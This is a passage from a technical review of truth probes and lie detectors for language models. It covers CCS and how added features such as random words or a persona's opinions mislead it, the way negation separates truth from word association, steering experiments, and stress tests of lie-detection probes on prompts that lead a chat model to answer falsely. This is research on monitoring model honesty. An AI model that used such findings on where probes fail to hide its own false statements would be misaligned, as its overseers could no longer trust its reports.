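and the corrected confidence loss stays the same because it takes the minimum over the same four numbers. The new probe has exactly the old loss and agrees with $g$ everywhere.

Farquhar and colleagues note that this result shows only that such probes exist. They may not be linear, and training may never find them. When an activation has more entries than the training set has texts, even a linear probe can fit almost any sorting of the training pairs. But an arbitrary sorting would not carry over to new pairs, because that requires a feature the model represents. The proof therefore removes the reason for expecting that feature to be truth, and experiments are needed to show which features CCS finds.

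### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added a feature to the text and checked whether the probes learned it instead of the right answer. They used T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, they tested two standard methods that don't use consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters. They applied both methods to the difference between the two activations in each pair.

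In one experiment, each contrast pair contained the same film review twice, once followed by the claim that its sentiment was positive and once by the claim that it was negative. The researchers added "Banana" to a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods' accuracy at classifying the reviews dropped to chance. PCA and k-means sorted the pairs by the added word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Some of these probes did so with 100% accuracy.

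The next experiment used a more realistic distractor than the word "Banana". The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and, after each review, gave her opinion, again chosen at random. The probes for Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The instruction-trained T5 model was more robust and showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may not have tracked an opinion as such, since a feature that marks whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matches the one at the end of the text would produce the same result.

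To avoid such verbal cues, they also gave Alice an opinion that the prompt did not state for the item being tested. The task was to name the topic of a text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave her wrong answer for companies and the right answer for other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate, and the instruction-trained model showed no effect. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce this result on three other models. They reproduced the effect of random words, but found that Alice's stated opinions distracted the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

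*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) supports the general finding, reporting that every method it tested became less accurate when the data contained a prominent feature other than truth. On LIAR, a dataset of political claims, the answers from all the methods except ensembles of PCA probes matched each claim's political leaning better than its truth, even though the prompt asked whether the claim was factually correct. Political leaning is a much more realistic distraction than a random word because it occurs in real statements without the experimenter adding it.

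### Contrast pairs do most of the work

The consistency loss seems to contribute little to the accuracy of CCS. In Burns and colleagues' own tests, PCA on the differences within pairs reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, explain why. With weights $w$, the rule that classifies a pair reduces to whether

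$$w\cdot(\tilde h^+-\tilde h^-)>0$$

so only the difference between the two activations matters for the answer. They tested several losses that reward a large difference. Averaged over five datasets and four sets of activations, CCS was 71.1% accurate, PCA 73.1%, and the best new loss 75.6%, although they had used labels to tune it. Directions chosen at random reached 63.9%, which makes the score of CCS look less impressive. They also advise against reading the scores as probabilities. On one dataset the probe was far more confident with activations from one half of UnifiedQA, where its accuracy was 52.3%, than with those from the other half, where it was 97.8%.

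CCS thus tends to find whichever feature differs most strongly within the pairs, so it matters whether a dataset contains one such feature or several. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) restates the search as an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that yields a set of directions with a number for each. It uses these numbers to judge how well a dataset isolates a single feature. A researcher could use them to detect a distraction like "Banana", but not to confirm that the only strong feature in a dataset is truth.

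### Cluster normalization

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractions before training. At first sight it is odd that "Banana" should mislead CCS at all, because the word appears in both members of a pair and should cancel out of the difference. They suggest that it changes how the model represents the final label. Suppose that the activations for "positive" and "negative" differ by a vector $d_B$ in texts with "Banana" and by $d_S$ in texts with "Shed", and that truth adds $t$ or $-t$ to this difference. Ordinary normalization subtracts the average, $(d_B+d_S)/2$, and leaves

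$$\pm t+\tfrac12(d_B-d_S)\ \text{ with "Banana"},\qquad \pm t-\tfrac12(d_B-d_S)\ \text{ with "Shed"}$$

If $\tfrac12(d_B-d_S)$ is larger than $t$, the added word is the strongest feature in the differences.

To fix this, they average the two activations of each pair, cluster these averages, and normalize each cluster separately. If one cluster holds the "Banana" pairs and another the "Shed" pairs, the procedure subtracts $d_B$ from the first and $d_S$ from the second, leaving only $\pm t$. On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with random words and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's opinions. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94 and 0.85 respectively. The accuracy of PCA rose from 0.51 to 0.81 with random words, but only from 0.68 to 0.69 with Alice's opinions.

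The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about which member is true, and Laurito and colleagues name this as a possible weakness. The assumption looks doubtful for statements and their negations. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" share the strong association between Paris and France, which would remain in the average, and in pairs with such an association the affirmative member is the true one. If the algorithm clustered pairs by association, truth would add the same $t$ to every difference in a cluster, and the normalization would remove it. The published tests used final labels instead of negated sentences, so they don't show whether this happens.

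Cluster normalization also doesn't answer the argument about coherence. It removes features that split the data into clusters, but another agent's beliefs don't have to split the data that way. Laurito and colleagues say their method can't separate a model's own knowledge from its representation of a simulated person's knowledge. On a set of common misconceptions and similar claims, CCS had an accuracy of 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalization, the accuracies were 0.65 and 0.76.

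### Polarity-aware CCS

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, left CCS training unchanged and added two measures of how a trained probe handles opposite statements. Each pair contained a safe statement and a harmful one, such as "Feminists advocate equality" and a hostile claim about feminists. They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement, giving four texts per pair. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the probe's scores for the safe statement with "Yes" and with "No", and let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be the corresponding scores for the harmful one.

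Polar Consistency measures whether agreeing with one statement goes with rejecting the other:

$$\text{PC}=\tfrac12\big[(s^+-r^-)^2+(s^--r^+)^2\big]\cdot\operatorname{sign}(s^+-r^+)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(r^--s^-)$$

It is close to 0 when the scores match as they should, and negative when the probe prefers one statement with "Yes" added and the other with "No". The Contradiction Index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

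$$\text{CI}=s^+r^++s^-r^-$$

Lower values mean less contradiction. Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the measures with invented scores:

| Case | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $r^+$ | $r^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favors the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
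| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

A good score on these measures doesn't show that a probe is accurate, so accuracy needs a separate check, which Sadiekh and colleagues include. A probe that scored every text 0 would get the ideal value of 0 on both measures, and the case without a clear preference has the lowest Contradiction Index in the table.

They applied the method to 16 language models. In one dataset, every pair consists of a statement and its negation, and "not" occurs in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. A probe that only detected "not" could therefore separate harmful from safe with about 53% accuracy. In a control version, the meaningless string "ttt" replaces "not". Among the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average, whereas negated and freely reworded pairs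 differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on these two measures. The probes' scores therefore depend on real negation, at least at the layers where the probes separated the two kinds of statement reasonably well.

Polarity-aware CCS can expose a probe that has learned the wrong feature of a contrast pair. If a probe scored every text ending in "Yes" 0.97 and every text ending in "No" 0.03, its Contradiction Index would be 0.94. But a good result doesn't establish that a probe detects truth, because both measures test for coherence, and Levinstein and Herrmann's argument concerns other coherent properties. A probe for what most people consider acceptable to say could pass, and the table shows that a probe consistently favoring harmful claims does almost as well as one favoring safe claims.

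## Why does negation pull truth and plausibility apart?

A statement and its negation can also serve as ordinary labeled examples. Adding "not" reverses a statement's truth value but doesn't change the association between the things it names. A dataset with both forms therefore contains true statements with a weak association and false statements with a strong one, both of which are missing from affirmative data.

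### Four sentences about Paris

With +1 for "true" or "strong" and −1 for "false" or "weak", the sentences about Paris look like this:

| Statement | Polarity | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | affirmative | true (+1) | strong (+1) |
| The city of Paris is in Japan | affirmative | false (−1) | weak (−1) |
| The city of Paris is not in France | negated | false (−1) | strong (+1) |
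| The city of Paris is not in Japan | negated | true (+1) | weak (−1) |

Truth and association agree in both affirmative sentences and disagree in both negated ones, so their correlation is +1 in the first pair and −1 in the second. If all four kinds of sentence are equally common, the correlation is 0. More generally, if a share $q$ of the statements contains "not", and half of the statements of each polarity are true, the correlation is

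$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q\cdot(-1)=1-2q$$

With the 3% of negated statements in Levinstein and Herrmann's mixed training data, the correlation could still be about 0.93.

When the four kinds are equally common, truth is also uncorrelated with polarity, so detecting "not" doesn't help either. A linear probe can't separate true from false sentences by combining association and polarity. Suppose its score is $\alpha$ times the association plus $\beta$ times the polarity, with +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The two true sentences then score $\alpha+\beta$ and $-\alpha-\beta$, and the two false ones score $-\alpha+\beta$ and $\alpha-\beta$. Each pair adds up to 0, so the true sentences can't both score higher than both false ones. A linear probe that separates all four kinds must use something that the language model has already computed from the association and the "not" together.

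### Why the associated word stays likely

Association depends on the facts, while likelihood depends on the language model, so the two could differ. For example, a model might give "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is in" and a low probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Likelihood would then match truth in both cases, and negation would not separate them.

Language models have generally not adjusted their predictions for negation. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT, an early model, on sentence openings such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative case and in none of the negated cases. Marks and Tegmark give an example of likely but false text from LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model, which continued "China is not a country in" with "Asia". *Language models are not naysayers* (2023)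 found that models tended to produce similar outputs with and without the negation, and that larger models were less sensitive to it.

More recent models do respond to "not", but often too weakly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in the negation. For each prompt, they checked which of two next words the model gave the higher probability. The models were right on 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of negated ones, with errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, the negation shifted the odds towards the correct word for the negated prompt. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes the associated word (here, "bird"). When they switched that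 attention off, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%.

Negation would also separate truth from plausibility in a model trained only on true sentences, because a negated sentence can have many more true endings. If the ending must be a country, "The city of Paris is in" has one true ending, while "The city of Paris is not in" has nearly 200. If a truthful writer picked among those 200 at random, each would have a probability of about 0.5%, so every true negated sentence would be unlikely text. Real writers instead mostly deny what somebody might have expected, so words associated with the subject remain plausible after "not".

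Research on human readers suggests that how unexpected a true negated sentence seems depends on its ending. Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, measured the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is less expected. An earlier experiment they describe had found a larger response to the last word of the true sentence "A bee is not a truck" than to that of the false sentence "A bee is not an insect". Their own experiment used endings that were more alike, as in "George Clooney is not an actor" and "George Clooney is not a singer". The true negated sentences again tended to produce the larger response, but this time the difference was not significant. Participants also rated true sentences as more natural than false ones, with or without a negation.

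If language models behave similarly, the conflict between truth and likelihood should be strongest when the wrong ending is far-fetched. "The city of Toronto is not in the United States" is true, and someone might well have a reason to write it. "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is also true, but hardly anyone would have a reason to write it. Datasets that draw the wrong country at random contain mostly sentences like the second.

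### The curated datasets

Marks and Tegmark built their curated datasets from statements that were uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough that the model was likely to have learned whether they were true. The last criterion matters because a probe can't detect a truth value that the model hasn't learned. They used messier datasets as harder tests, one of which includes "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labeled "true".

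Six of the curated sets form three pairs:

| Set | Template | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of X is in Y | 1,496 |
| neg_cities | The city of X is not in Y | 1,496 |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word X means Y | 354 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word X does not mean Y | 354 |
| larger_than | X is larger than Y | 1,980 |
| smaller_than | X is smaller than Y | 1,980 |

The city statements use places with more than 500,000 inhabitants, excluding city-states and names that several cities share. Each city appears in one true statement and one false one, so its name alone does not predict the label. The false countries were drawn in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China", which has many large cities, would have been true more often than not. With these controls, only the pairing of city and country predicts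 the label, so the obvious alternative to truth is that a probe detects how strongly the two are associated.

The Spanish set pairs half the words with their correct translation and the other half with a random English word from the same list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then checked the statements and removed words with several possible translations.

The comparisons use the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that aren't multiples of ten, and each set contains all 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. These sets contain no "not", and eighty-one is no more closely associated with sixty-four than with eighty-two. But they have a confound of the same form. In larger_than, a statement is true exactly when the first number is larger, and in smaller_than exactly when it is smaller. A probe trained only on larger_than could learn the order of the numbers instead of truth, and would then get every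 smaller_than statement wrong.

Bürger and colleagues reused both negated sets and wrote negated versions of statements on three more topics.

### How strongly likelihood follows truth

The revised version of *The Geometry of Truth*, from 2024, gives the correlation between truth and log-probability for four of the sets. A comment on the forum post *how well do truth probes generalise* specifies the measure for the negated sets as the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the full statement. A correlation with a yes-or-no label is hard to picture, but one can convert it. If half the statements are true, and $d$ is the difference between the mean log-probabilities of true and false statements, in units of the standard deviation within each group, then

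$$r=\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

Assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions of equal width, $d$ also gives the AUROC that log-probability would reach if one used it as a truth score. The last two columns are calculated in this way:

| Set | Correlation $r$ | Difference $d$ | AUROC of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities | +0.85 | +3.2 | 0.99 |
| neg_cities | −0.63 | −1.6 | 0.13 |
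| sp_en_trans | +0.95 | +6.1 | above 0.99 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | −0.89 | −3.9 | below 0.01 |

On the affirmative sets, log-probability would separate true from false statements almost perfectly, so a probe could score well there by tracking likelihood alone. On the negated sets, log-probability would rank most false statements above the true ones. A probe that does well on both kinds of set must therefore be using something other than log-probability.

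The differences are smaller in the negated sets, by about half for cities and a third for Spanish words. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that "not" moves the odds in the right direction, but not far enough. It also means that likelihood is only an approximate substitute for association, whose correlation with truth in a negated set is exactly −1.

For the number comparisons, Marks and Tegmark found almost no correlation between a statement's probability and its truth. LLaMA-13B gave the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

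### A model with two features

In LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated clearly within each set, but not always along the same direction. In the layer they plotted, the truth directions for cities and neg_cities were about perpendicular, and those for larger_than and smaller_than pointed in opposite ways. They considered three explanations in the first version of the paper:

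- The model represents no truth, only features such as association or the size of numbers, each of which matches truth in some of the sets.
- The model represents truth, but separately for each type of statement, such as negations and comparisons.
- The model has a single truth feature, together with others whose correlation with truth changes from set to set.

They favored the last explanation, which they called misalignment from correlational inconsistency. In its simplest form, one feature correlates with truth in both sets of a pair, while a second correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. For cities, association is the natural candidate for the second feature.

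Let $\theta_+$ be the direction of the stable feature and $\theta_-$ that of the flipping one, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. If $a$ and $b$ are the amounts by which true and false statements differ along them, then the differences of means in the two sets are

$$\delta_{\text{aff}}=a\,\theta_++b\,\theta_-,\qquad \delta_{\text{neg}}=a\,\theta_+-b\,\theta_-$$

and the cosine of the angle between them is

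$$\cos(\delta_{\text{aff}},\delta_{\text{neg}})=\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

If association dominates, the cosine is close to −1 and the directions are nearly opposite. If the two features are equally strong, the directions are perpendicular, and if the stable feature dominates, they nearly coincide. The same model thus covers all the arrangements in the plots. The balance between $a$ and $b$ can differ between layers.

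A mass-mean probe trained on cities alone uses $\delta_{\text{aff}}$. When it meets negated statements, its scores for true and false ones differ on average by

$$\delta_{\text{aff}}\cdot\delta_{\text{neg}}=a^2-b^2$$

The probe therefore works on negated statements only if the stable feature is stronger than association. If the two are equally strong, the probe does no better than chance, and if association is stronger, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. For example, with $a=1$ and $b=2$, the difference is 5 on affirmative statements and −3 on negated ones, even though the model represents truth in both.

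Training on both sets changes this. If a share $q$ of the training statements contains "not", the difference of means over all of them is

$$(1-q)\,\delta_{\text{aff}}+q\,\delta_{\text{neg}}=a\,\theta_++(1-2q)\,b\,\theta_-$$

The flipping feature shrinks by the factor $1-2q$, which is also the correlation between truth and association in the mixed data. When the shares are equal, the flipping feature disappears and only $\theta_+$ remains. Logistic regression doesn't follow this average exactly and can suppress the flipping feature further.

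The algebra removes only features whose correlation with truth flips between the two sets, so any feature that correlates with truth in the same way in both, including common belief, remains part of $\theta_+$.

### What the transfer experiments showed

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on some datasets and tested them on others with a different topic or structure. As the model predicts, probes generalized better when trained on statements together with their opposites, such as cities with neg_cities or larger_than with smaller_than. In the larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations.

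The last result is the hardest to explain without a shared feature. The comparisons contain no Spanish, no vocabulary pairs and no "not". If the model represented only association and the size of numbers, we wouldn't expect a probe for the order of two numbers to work on translations. Separate truth features for comparisons and for word meanings wouldn't explain it either, unless the model stored them along similar directions. The result counts against the view that each dataset has only its own confound, but the shared feature could still be something other than truth, such as agreement with what the model has learned from its training text.

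The gain from adding neg_cities is weaker evidence. Marks and Tegmark point out that most of it came from better accuracy on neg_sp_en_trans, the other dataset with negations. The probe may have improved there because its training data included sentences with "not", rather than because it had learned a more general form of truth.

But the two-feature model also predicts a gain there. On affirmative test sets, association agrees with truth, so a probe that uses association loses nothing, and removing it can't help much. Removing it helps only where association disagrees with truth, which among the curated sets is mainly the negated ones. The concentrated gain is therefore compatible with both readings.

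Finding perpendicular directions doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Suppose the model had one feature for truth in affirmative statements, along a direction $u$, and an unrelated one for truth in negated statements, along a perpendicular direction $v$. A probe trained on both sets could use $u+v$ to classify all the statements correctly, and it would also transfer to negated statements about Spanish words. If we write $u=a\,\theta_++a\,\theta_-$ and $v=a\,\theta_+-a\,\theta_-$, this becomes the two-feature model with $a=b$. The two accounts then describe the same arrangement of activations, so good results on mixed data don't confirm either one.

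The comparisons are more useful here. Training on both sets of comparisons instead of larger_than alone also improved accuracy on other sets, although it added no negation and no topic that those sets share. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that opposites reduce the influence of features other than truth. That seems right, although the evidence comes from one pair of very artificial sets. It supports the general idea of a flipping feature better than any specific claim about "not".

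The training method matters too. In the 2023 version, which used LLaMA-13B, probes trained on cities and neg_cities reached an average accuracy of 73% with logistic regression, 86% with the mass-mean method and 84% with CCS. Balanced data were therefore not enough to produce a good probe. CCS also did far better here than in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, where its results were near chance, but the model, layer and statements all differed, so it's unclear which of these explains the gap.

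These accuracies are better evidence about directions than about usable classifiers. Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's own mean activation before applying a probe, which removes any overall shift between affirmative and negated statements. Someone checking a single sentence has no such mean to subtract. The paper also does not settle where to put the threshold between true and false, because many of the training sets did not determine one that would work on other data.

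### Negation as a test on newer models

*Represented but misread* tested more recent models on the two city sets and found a clear case of a flipping feature. In two base models, a probe trained on affirmative statements tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with sensitivities that correspond to an AUROC of about 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the AUROC was about 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 0.98 for Apertus. The paper interprets the inverted direction as association between city and country. In the two-feature model, $b$ was larger than $a$ before fine-tuning and smaller afterwards.

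These probes read the activation from which the model was about to answer "True" or "False", so they might have picked up the upcoming answer instead. That could explain the result for Apertus, whose answers changed from mostly inverted to perfect, but not the result for the OLMo 2 base model, where the probe's ranking was inverted even though the model's answers leaned slightly in the correct direction.

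Probes trained on the negated statements themselves were perfectly accurate in all six base models, and the paper concludes that the models had combined the fact with the negation. This doesn't follow, because association alone would also predict every label in neg_cities. The transfer from affirmative to negated statements in the fine-tuned models is much better evidence for that conclusion.

*Social Priors* (2026) uses negation to check a probe's measurement of what a model has learned. It fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B to accept one of four descriptions of a world and reject the other three, then measured claims about each world along a truth direction taken from the original model. In all 12 cases that the experiments could test, adding "not" lowered claims about the world a model was trained to accept and raised claims about the rejected worlds. If fine-tuning had only strengthened associations,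 claims about the accepted world should have stayed high when negated.

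## Do truth probes detect more than how likely a text is?

The negated statements show that an accurate truth probe can't be following log-probability alone. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to detect likelihood, using text in which truth played no part, and tested whether these probes could tell true statements from false ones.

### The likely dataset

Their *likely* dataset contains 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, which LLaMA-13B generated without a prompt. Only the last token was controlled, and it was either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. One "likely" passage describes a market report on women's sweaters and breaks off after "This study covers the latent demand outlook for". An "unlikely" one is a programmer's question that ends with "I have installed python 3.7 together". Neither ending completes a claim that could be true or false.

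Marks and Tegmark trained probes on LLaMA-2 models to tell the two kinds of passage apart, then applied them to true and false statements. The probes were accurate on the affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide. They did worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones. Their average accuracy over all test sets was poor.

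These results rule out the simplest deflationary account, in which truth probes find only the direction for likely text. The scores below chance are the most informative, because they suggest that the probes with those scores also detected likelihood in the factual statements, which led them to misclassify statements where likelihood and truth conflict. Scores at chance could have meant that these probes had learned something specific to sweaters and Python.

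But improbable wording differs from an implausible claim. "Together" is an unlikely word after "python 3.7", whereas "The city of Paris is in Japan" is an implausible claim in ordinary English. A model could represent the two separately, and a probe trained on the likely dataset would then have learned to detect only improbable wording.

Negation only partly solves this problem. "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true even though it pairs two things that don't belong together, so negated statements do separate truth from association. But the claim as a whole is also entirely credible, while the false claim "The city of Paris is not in France" is not. Separating truth from credibility requires credible falsehoods, such as "The city of Toronto is in the United States", and surprising truths.

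The factual sets and the likely passages also differ in where the probe reads the activation. In the factual sets, it reads the activation at the full stop after a complete statement. The likely passages don't end with a full stop, so the probe presumably reads the activation at the token whose likelihood varies. A feature for an unexpected token need not lie along the same direction as a feature for an unexpected sentence.

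### Adding a direction to the activations

To test whether the model uses what a probe has found, Marks and Tegmark changed the model's activations while it judged a statement. The prompt gave two Spanish translations labeled TRUE or FALSE and a third for the model to label. If the third translation was false, they added a vector $\theta$ along the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement, and if it was true, they subtracted $\theta$.

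They measured the effect by the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts, $PD=P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$. Let $PD^+$ be its average for true statements, $PD^-$ its average for false ones, and $PD^-_*$ its average for false ones after the change. The normalized indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE}=\frac{PD^-_*-PD^-}{PD^+-PD^-}$$

If the average is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and adding $\theta$ raises the latter to 0.32, the effect is $1.12/1.6=0.70$. A value of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model judged false statements TRUE as confidently as it judges real truths. The measure for turning true statements false works the same way. With mass-mean probes, the effects were:

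| Training data | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | LLaMA-2-70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities and neg_cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| larger_than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| likely | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The last row is puzzling because the likely direction classifies truth poorly, yet it made the 13B model treat false statements as true almost as effectively as the direction from cities did. In the 70B model it was more effective. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the close match between truth and likelihood in the Spanish statements may be responsible, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer.

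Their suggestion is plausible because every test statement was affirmative. False affirmative translations are also unlikely, so pushing them towards "likely" makes them resemble true ones. Negated translations would be a better test because the false ones are mostly the likely ones. A truth direction should still push these false statements towards TRUE, but a likelihood direction should not.

But the match applies equally to true and false statements, so it can't explain why the likely direction was much better at making the model treat false statements as true than the reverse. All the truth directions showed the opposite pattern.

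The length of the push may also matter. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, by the probe's own score, it moves the average false statement in the training data to the average true one. For a mass-mean probe, that vector is exactly the difference of means, $\delta$. For logistic regression with weights $w$, the same rule gives

$$\theta=\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w,\qquad \|\theta\|=\|\delta\|\cos\varphi$$

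where $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $\delta$. The logistic vector is therefore always shorter than the mass-mean vector from the same data, unless the two directions coincide. This could explain part of the large gap between the methods in the 13B model, where logistic regression reached only 0.05 to 0.33 for false to true. In the likely set, the length of $\delta$ depends on how far apart likely and unlikely passages lie, which has nothing to do with truth. The published comparison does not include a random vector of the same length, so it's hard to say how much of the 0.70 comes from the direction and how much from the size of the push.

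Accuracy and causal effect also diverged for the number comparisons. Adding smaller_than to the training data made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model it reduced the mass-mean probe's causal effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Because the test statements don't separate truth from likelihood, the interventions can't show whether the model uses truth or likelihood.

### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

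Likelihood could matter in a different way. Even if a probe's score doesn't measure likelihood, the signal behind it might exist only in text that resembles the model's training data. Haller and colleagues tested this by altering statements in five ways:

- one to five wrong, missing or extra characters at random positions
- stray punctuation marks, every 25 characters in the mildest version and every 5 in the harshest
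- the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation, the only alteration that changes the meaning

They applied these to Azaria and Mitchell's statements and to questions with candidate answers from the benchmarks OpenBookQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA. They used average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered text was to each of ten models. They could check this measure for OLMo because its training data are public. Across twelve versions of the simple statements, perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the word sequences occurred in the training text.

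For each alteration, they trained new probes on the altered statements and tested them on other statements altered the same way. A drop in AUROC therefore means that true and false statements became harder to separate in the activations, not just that an old probe failed to transfer.

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the high AUROC for simple statements declined as perplexity rose. This happened with a linear probe, with a nonlinear one, and when the researchers asked the model itself whether the statement was correct. Haller and colleagues summarize each decline as the slope of a line fitted to AUROC against perplexity. For the nonlinear probe, some of the slopes were:

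| Model | Simple statements | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

These slopes are hard to convert into an amount of lost performance. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't be below −1, so they must be on some other scale. Comparing them between models is also risky. If all text is more predictable to the larger Llama model, the same alterations cover a narrower range of perplexity, and the same fall in AUROC gives a steeper line. The flat slopes for Gemma are also hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that truth representations collapse in unfamiliar text.

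The pattern is clearer within one model. For the 8B model, stray punctuation, typos and inverted word order lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Restricting MMLU to questions the model answered correctly hardly changed the slope, so the decline isn't limited to questions the model gets wrong.

Yet perplexity can't be the whole cause. Translation lowered AUROC without making the text measurably less likely, and less familiar MMLU topics were not consistently more fragile. Some alterations may also remove information. For example, a random error in a short statement can fall on the city's name, and the model may then be unable to identify the city.

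These results suggest that the signal weakens in unusual text, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a probe outside clean test sentences. They don't show that the probes were measuring likelihood, because typing errors make both true and false statements less likely and so don't favor either label.

Haller and colleagues found that negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' AUROC, and they conclude that the representations are robust to negation. But when every statement in a set is negated, word association still predicts the labels.

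### Setting truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

A more direct test makes the false answer the likely one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that does this, and two more that set truth against other properties. The paper studies lie detection, where a probe has to flag false statements that a chat model makes itself. In all three datasets, the same prompt precedes a true answer and a false one, so an AUROC near 0 suggests that the probe tracks the competing property.

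The likelihood set has 100 true and 100 false answers. The prompt is a game about simple properties of numbers, such as whether 7 is prime, in which each false answer earns a point. After sixteen rounds, nearly all of them answered falsely, the model's average log-probabilities correspond to about 99.9% for the false answers and 1.2% for the true ones. The false answer was more likely in every pair.

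The persona-belief set is the same size. The system prompt (the instructions at the start of a chat) tells the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The true answer is 42 and the false one is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with Nora's view, so answering 42 breaks no instruction.

For compliance, there are 200 answers of each kind. For example, the system prompt might require a single integer in square brackets, and the question might be "What is 7+6?". The true answer, "(13)", breaks the format, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. Other items require parentheses, so the bracket shape doesn't reveal the label.

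Von Klinski and colleagues ran the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They took eight linear probes from earlier research, named after their designers, and adapted one of them to chats, which makes nine. The probes differ mainly in their training data:

- Marks/Bürger Truth: affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words, as plain text
- Marks/Bürger Lie: the same statements, as replies to a request to state a fact
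- Zou RepE and Goldowsky-Dill RepE: scientific facts that follow an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be untruthful
- Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay: scenes in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive
- Cooney DYL: the model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether its previous answer was a lie
- Cundy DolusChat: nearly 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies, with both kinds following the same prompts
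- MacDiarmid CP: one contrast, between "yes" and "no" as replies to "Are you a helpful AI?"
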